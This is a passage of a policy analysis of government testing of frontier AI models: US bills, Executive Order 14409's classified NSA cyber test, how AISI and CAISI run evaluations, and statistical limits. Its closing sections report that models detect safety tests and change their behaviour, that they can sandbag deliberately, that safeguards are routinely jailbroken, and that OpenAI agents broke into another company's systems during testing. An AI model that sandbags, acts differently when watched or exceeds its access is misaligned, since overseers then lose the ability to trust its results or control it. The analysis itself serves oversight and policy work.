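The risk of leniency is clearest with private verifiers, because they depend on repeat business from a few rich developers. The July FRONTIER text tries to prevent this by requiring licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and report where their money comes from. The government must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report faults. The safeguards are weaker for the separate yearly audit of whether a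 large developer follows its own framework. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and hires the auditor.

Government evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not compete for customers, but they might grow sympathetic to the people they work with every day or hope to be hired by the company. The department that oversees the evaluators also matters. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

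Having more than one enforcer is a further protection. The June version of the Obernolte-Trahan plan would have let state attorneys general receive the confidential reports and share enforcement with the federal government, so capturing one office would not be enough to block enforcement. But it would also have overridden many state AI laws. For that reason, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the plan harmful on balance, even while calling it the best federal framework yet proposed. The July bill narrowed the override to new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

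None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have overridden them and added a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft would override some of them. A federal law that overrides stronger state laws and then goes unenforced could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

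### Smaller developers

Compliance costs weigh more on a small company than on a large one, and a licensing system could protect the leaders from competition. The July FRONTIER text deals with this through thresholds:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations counts as a frontier developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it owes transparency reports and incident reports.
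- A large frontier developer has also taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for the yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has taken more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Only these companies face assessment by a licensed verifier.

A start-up with $20 million to spend would fall far below the thresholds for the heavier duties, so the objection is weak against this bill, although it would be stronger against a licensing law with a low threshold. The bill may even cover too little, because it allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law covers, and officials would need Congress to lower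 the thresholds.

Large developers complain about the burden of audits and data-sharing. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry resistance to both in the June plan, which set a $1 million penalty for a violation. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that has taken in $5 billion over three years. A penalty that small would hardly affect a launch, so the plan would have relied on the threat of a court order.

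### Britain's undecided plans

British proposals cover the same range, from the Tony Blair Institute's bare statute for AISI to ControlAI's independent regulator. Apart from a possible extension of cyber-security law to loss of control, ministers have not said what kind of law they would choose. Narayan's September letter is compatible with any of the three, or with no new law. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI in October as treading "a delicate path", keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while calls for regulation grew louder.

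A legal right of access would be harder for Britain to enforce than for the United States, because most of the leading developers are American. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU imposes duties on companies that sell models in its market. A company could respond by launching late in Britain, or not at all, and AISI might then see the model only after its release elsewhere.

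Even so, a legal duty would have strengthened developers' position in September 2026, when the White House asked them to hold new models back from AISI. British law did not require them to provide the models. If it had, they could have told Washington that delay would shut them out of the British market. They might still have complied, but they would have had a reason to object.

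## The case for testing by national security agencies

All three bills before Congress would give the Commerce Department the government's new powers over AI models. One argument for giving the work to intelligence agencies instead is that much of the information needed to judge the gravest dangers is secret. Those dangers are that a model might help someone break into a power grid or build a weapon.

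Hacking is the clearest example. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could start repairs. Suppose a later model finds a flaw in the software that runs water-treatment plants. A civilian tester can record the flaw, but judging how much the discovery helps an attacker requires knowing whether hostile governments have already found it and which plants they have already hacked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive systems, collects that kind of information, and testers without security clearances cannot see it.

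A tester needs the correct answers to judge whether a model gives correct advice about a nuclear device, and US law keeps many of those answers secret. Keeping the questions secret also protects the test, because a developer who knew them could train its model to do badly on those questions alone, making the model look safer than it was.

Intelligence agencies also have cleared staff and secure buildings, which matter because an unreleased model that can break into banks is a target for theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, which is a reason to assign testing to agencies experienced in protecting secrets. The report also says early review should help agencies find vulnerabilities and ways to abuse models sooner. An intelligence agency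 that finds a dangerous flaw can warn the operators of the affected systems, while a safety institute would first have to persuade another agency to act.

The claim that the staff are already in place holds better for the NSA than for its partners. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) found that the NSA had largely escaped steep cuts, though it lost leaders in what the center calls a politically motivated purge. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

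### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump adopted much of this reasoning in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for developers whose models do well enough on it to cause concern.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who must be consulted |
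|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test and design the voluntary framework | Treasury; the NSA, for the Secretary of War; CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the President's science and technology assistant; NIST, for the Commerce Secretary |
| Make the determination on covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; Director of CISA; other War Department officials as appropriate |
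| Choose trusted partners | Developers together with the federal government | Nobody named |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws and their repair | Treasury | National Cyber Director; NSA; CISA |

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director. Literally, that phrase means setting the threshold, but most commentators think the Director also decides whether each model exceeds it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

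The voluntary framework allows a developer to do three things. It can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. And it can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, but another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models.

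NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has a minor role. Its director is consulted on the test and the framework but is not among the officials whom the NSA Director must consult on covered models. The order does not mention CAISI. Companies that already test with CAISI, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, may continue to do so, as The Next Web noted when Trump signed the order.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one.

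### When the 30 days end

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly say it ends at public release. Breaking Defense described access for 30 days before publication, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described a period before public release. The Congressional Research Service reports the wording correctly, and Just Security points out the common mistake.

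If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, it would offer the government access from about 1 September under the order. The order does not limit how long the banks and hospitals can have the model to themselves, so the developer could postpone the public release or cancel it. According to Just Security, a developer and the government could keep a powerful model within a small group indefinitely.

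This complicates the main defence of the 30-day limit. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he did not want to slow American companies down. David Sacks, who left his post as White House AI adviser in March but reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true for developers that already planned to start with a few partners, but one that wanted to launch to everyone at once would have to add a stage.

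### The framework nobody has published

Officials met the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it did not plan to publish the text.

The fullest account of the framework comes from people briefed on it, whom Axios quoted in *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Various officials, rather than a single agency, review each model. The government asked companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible.

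During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the word to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework may restrict a company's internal use of its model, a use that many earlier proposals ignored. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while working on tests of an unreleased model.

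The order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. In August, a White House official defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the text that month under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exceptions. The group sued four parts of the government on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

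The two sides agreed in September on what the government would search for. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials then declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, they withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

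These reasons don't fit well with what officials said in August. If the framework was unclassified then, they need to explain which parts are classified now. Perhaps the text reveals something about the secret threshold. The exemption for deliberations usually protects drafts and internal advice, but the framework is a finished text that officials have discussed with outside companies. The letter is only the government's position, which a court can still reject.

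### The same agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA set its threshold too low and labelled a model that can only repeat well-known attacks, the developer could not show what went wrong because it cannot see the test, and nobody outside the process would have the access to notice. A company that declines to join the programme can still have its model labelled, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute said in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense.

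A defender of the order can reply that the Director must consult other agencies, though this is a weak check because all the officials involved answer to the same President. A defender can also argue that every additional person who sees a secret test makes a leak more likely.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. This would involve outsiders without making the test public. The centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, which would limit the cost. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

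The proposal deals better with pressure from developers than with pressure from the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds the centres that would check the NSA's work. The centres might still catch technical mistakes, but they would have some reason to avoid a public quarrel with their sponsor.

The NSA also has its own interest in the models. In a memorandum issued three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. The agency might sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret, or restrict a model to a few partners, when a civilian tester would want the flaw fixed and the model released with better safeguards.

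### What has to stay secret

The reasons for keeping test questions secret do not apply to every part of the system. A hostile government could learn something from the exact questions, and perhaps from the threshold, but much less from rules on how developers submit a model, how long partners may use it before the public does, or who can appeal.

Critics of the secrecy come from several camps. Forlini quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision not to publish "baffling". Representative Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right asked for publication.

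Smaller companies also complain that competitors briefed by the White House can plan their next models around the rules, while companies that were not invited have to guess. Makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Foreign governments do not know whether they can be trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. That question matters to Britain's AISI, whose access was interrupted in September.

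Under Liu's proposal, the NSA's test would stay secret, but NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network could then check whether it qualified, and an outsider could notice if the government favoured a political ally over a better-qualified applicant.

Civilian testing has not always been much more open than testing by national security agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and CAISI stopped publishing its research for at least part of 2026. Moving testing to a civilian agency would make public reporting easier, but someone would still have to require it.

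### Risks the cyber test misses

The case for using intelligence agencies relies on weapons as well as hacking, but the order's test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not cross the threshold. Neither would a model that tended to evade human control, unless it was also good at hacking. The August framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which may be broader, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described the finished tests as measuring hacking.

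Starting with hacking made sense in June 2026 because Mythos had shown how quickly that danger was growing and the NSA already had the relevant expertise. CAISI's mandate covers biological and chemical risks, so the government could divide the subjects between the two bodies. It would then need a rule for combining their findings, but the order does not provide one. Without such a rule, an NSA clearance for cyber risk could look like a finding that the model is safe overall.

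The reported exclusion of open models leaves a larger gap. If someone discovers a danger after release, a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. Review before release is therefore more valuable for open models. The exclusion would make sense for Chinese models, whose developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but less sense for American ones.

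Timing also limits the review. If companies submit a model only when it is almost ready to launch, the government learns little about accidents during its development. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened while OpenAI was still running tests.

### How a voluntary review can become a licence

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, develops the licensing argument. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, instead of to everyone as planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light"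 for a broad launch, which followed the next day. Conner concludes that a company that has watched this happen cannot treat the next request as optional.

People with quite different politics agree with him. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. A company also could not easily challenge a refusal, because Executive Order 14409 gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

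OpenAI complied with the request but said in a statement that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Just Security reports that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations, so it was not objecting to government testing itself. Just Security also suggests that large developers can benefit from an informal system, because they have the access and influence to shape officials' decisions that smaller competitors lack.

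Supporters of the order can answer that the disclaimer still matters, because a company that refuses to submit a model breaks no law, and officials who want to stop a release must use some other legal power, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. Conner also goes further than his evidence when he describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply. The Brennan Center's account suggests that Commerce acted after another company warned it about a loophole in the Anthropic models' safeguards, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

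His argument requires only that developers believe refusing is risky, even if no case of punishment has been proven. Anthropic's experience gives them good reason to believe it. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power.

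The hardest case arises if, on day 30, the NSA thinks a model is too dangerous for hospitals and banks to receive but the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but the Brennan Center expects that it would hesitate because it could face legal and financial retaliation. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. The NSA could still run its classified test under such a law, but the government would have to defend its decision to a judge.

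## Can tests tell a government what it needs to know?

Ministers want tests to show what a new model can do and how much harm could follow, whether a civilian institute or an intelligence agency runs them. Tests are fairly good at showing what a model can do, but they reveal less about harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards are in place and how well the targets defend themselves.

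### How an evaluation works

Evaluators first choose which dangers to study. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, covers the misuse and control risks described earlier, as well as effects on society such as persuasion. These dangers are too broad to test directly, and testers would not let a model help build a real weapon to find out whether it could. They therefore measure abilities that an attacker would need, such as writing a working laboratory procedure.

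The next job is to build tasks. The simplest are questions that a computer can mark, and AISI has private sets of more than 280 each in chemistry and biology. In a harder task, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol, which other AI models score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. For hacking, the most realistic task is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because public hacking puzzles were too simple and left out the monitoring that real defenders do.

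Testers need access to the model. Developers usually keep it on their own computers and let AISI send it requests on agreed terms. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers instead downloaded the open-weight model and ran it on servers they controlled.

A test score depends on the testers' skill and effort as well as on the model. A model rarely shows its full ability at the first request. It does better with clear instructions and a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a long task in stages. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the computing budget that an unimproved one needed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics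 without a prompt that its developer had supplied.

A model can respond differently each time it tries the same task, so testers repeat each task, usually ten times at AISI. They also limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model may process in one attempt. Without a limit, one model could score higher than another just because it had more time to work.

The scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. On AISI's questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models exceeded the experts' scores by up to 60 per cent. That result doesn't show how much a model would help a beginner, who can already search the internet. Uplift studies measure this by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. In one study, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of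 writing a workable virology protocol as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply a success rate of about 34 per cent in the group with the model.

Tests of ability often use a version of the model with some safeguards switched off. In separate tests, specialists try to defeat the safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found a general way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The expert time needed ranged from ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Protection was best for biology and much less consistent elsewhere, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

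After testing, AISI works with developers to fix the weaknesses it found and publishes reports that leave out details of the most dangerous tasks. Its trends report also withholds the names of individual models and companies. According to the government's release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report was not meant to recommend policy, so ministers have to work out for themselves what the scores imply.

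### Two successes in ten attempts

A model might succeed in two of ten attempts to break into a simulated company network. Luck has a large effect over so few attempts, so the model's underlying success rate could be quite different from the 20 per cent that an official might write in a briefing. Statisticians allow for luck with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

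The bottom of the range is the rate at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. That rate is about 2.5 per cent: such a model would fail all ten attempts about 77.5 per cent of the time and succeed exactly once about 20 per cent of the time. The top is the rate at which two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 56 per cent. The true rate could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The same method gives these ranges for other results:

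| Successes | True success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

A minister who receives the two-in-ten result can conclude that the model is able to carry out the whole attack, because a model without the necessary skills would not complete dozens of linked steps by luck. The minister can also conclude that a low success rate is little reassurance where attackers can easily try again and failures go unnoticed. Even if the true rate were 3 per cent, an attacker would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about 95 per cent in a hundred.

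The minister cannot conclude that one in five attacks on real companies would work, because real companies may have staff watching for intruders. The result also does not show that the model is safer than an older one that succeeded four times. If a law set a limit of 25 per cent, the test could not establish whether the model was above or below it. If the testers had switched the safeguards off, the result would not show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

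Real results are much like this example. CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers used The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven. The difference between six and seven is too small to show which model is better. The difference between one and seven is more convincing, since two equally good models would differ by that much only about 2 per cent of the time.

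Counting completed steps in the same ten attempts separates the models better than counting complete successes. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

More attempts would also help. A full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 on two of Anthropic's older models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $8,500, which is little for a government facing a serious decision. But repetition only reduces the effect of luck. If the testers gave the model poor instructions or built an unrealistic network, the results would still be misleading after 100 runs.

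### When every attempt succeeds

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network whose designers had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a business network whose builders had considered likely threats and put the design through a security review.

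AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, by routes AISI had not intentionally created, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

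Here the small number of runs hardly matters. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate of at least 74 per cent on that network, and the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. The remaining doubts are about the network. Nobody was defending it, the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 notes a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes it harder to judge how strong a network the model can defeat, but it affects the comparison between models less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage.

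A perfect score also doesn't show how much further a model could go. Zero Energy cannot show which of the two newer models is better at hacking, or whether either could break into a network twice as hard. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". Testers now have to build another range before they can measure the next advance.

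The test result is already good enough for some decisions. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to it by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice is sensible whether the models would succeed against 20 per cent of real companies or 80 per cent. A government considering the more drastic step of keeping a model off the market would want to know how the model performs against active defenders and how easily users can defeat its safeguards.

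### How long before anyone can download it

Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, governments would like to measure how long defenders have before one matches the best closed models.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

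The gap was wider on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, even though it knows enough about hacking. The published figure of four to seven months reflects two different tests, and neither result is a forecast. The closed models in the comparison predate the large jump in ability that AISI saw in April 2026, and AISI warns that open models may not make the same jump on the same schedule.

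How far Kimi K3 appears to trail the leading closed models depends heavily on the milestone chosen. It completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after the first model to do so. Yet on ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. A minister who saw only the result from The Last Ones might think defenders had almost no time left, while one who saw only the ExploitBench result might relax. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, combines several cyber tests into one index and puts the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. That is close enough to AISI's estimate to suggest that defenders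 have months, rather than weeks or years.

Price also matters. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but someone who can make about 70 attempts for the price of one with a closed model may accept a lower success rate.

### Checking a developer's claims

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows what an independent test adds to a company's own figures. The developer, Z.ai, placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that the model could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

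On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent. The public mathematics tests would not have revealed this gap. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5 per cent, so the test was too easy to separate them. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public questions, or train on the answers by accident, so private tests are one of the more valuable things a government institute can own.

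CAISI's results were less clear on safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. An official who read only the first result would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were. CAISI also found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. That test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it does not show how useful they would be to an attacker.

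Even careful test scores depend on how the test is set up. CAISI's report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while its later assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 24 per cent on the same test. Perhaps the testers had changed a setting. The difference of under three points is trivial beside Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent, but it could decide a case if a law set an exact threshold.

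CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. By then anyone could have made a copy. The findings could help defenders and warn potential users, but it was too late to evaluate the model before deployment.

### Testing persuasion on people

Testing whether a chatbot changes people's minds requires human participants rather than a simulated network. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments by AISI staff and university researchers, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

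Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference than size. With such training, small open-source models could rival much larger and more expensive ones. Beckwith adds in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than training and instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The finding about size is probably the most useful to a government, because a law that applied only to models above a high threshold of training computation would miss a small model that a campaign had trained to persuade.

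With so many participants, chance is a minor problem compared with whether people would behave the same way at home. The participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* notes that few people may be willing to hold such long conversations in daily life.

AISI's other work on the subject was more reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 per cent of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a chatbot asked for information differs from one instructed to persuade. Neither study measured votes, so a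 minister who wanted to know whether AI had swung an election would need different evidence.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

A success proves that a model can do a task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Even after ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 31 per cent, and that figure assumes the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

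Testers often cannot be sure that they have found everything a model can do. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate models' abilities, because it often cannot retrain them, does not give them unlimited computing time and does not always build a special scaffold. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, while thousands of honest users improve the tools around it. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised success on one software benchmark by almost 40 per cent over a basic set-up. An institute with only a few days before a launch cannot repeat the two weeks of work that added nearly ten points to AISI's cyber score.

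Restricted access limits the evidence further. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. CAISI called the assessment preliminary and said which tests it had used, but a summary for ministers could easily omit that qualification.

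Testers can argue more convincingly that a model lacks an ability if it also fails at much easier tasks. A model that cannot find a simple flaw in a program is unlikely to take over a company's network. That argument worked for hacking a few years ago but no longer works for the leading models. Test results can also become outdated within months. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

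### Models that recognise a test

Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it will deceive its user or try to avoid monitoring. Their particular weakness is that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

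A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave well for reasons unrelated to the test, but its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Bad behaviour remains informative, since a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test may well also misbehave when it is not being observed.

Tests of ability are more reliable, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network. It could still fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when instructed to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that had decided on their own to underperform. It found none, although a few models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search covered models up to 2025 and looked for admissions in their written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that kept its intention out of that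 text.

AISI has also tried detecting sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models but less well when a larger model used tools to carry out a complicated task. Sandbagging may become harder still to detect, because several of the properties that let humans and other AI systems monitor a model are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

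More realistic tests would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and observing it in ordinary use would avoid the problem altogether. OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, but an institute would need the developer's permission to see the records of that monitoring. An unreleased model also has no public use to observe.

### The danger of a realistic test

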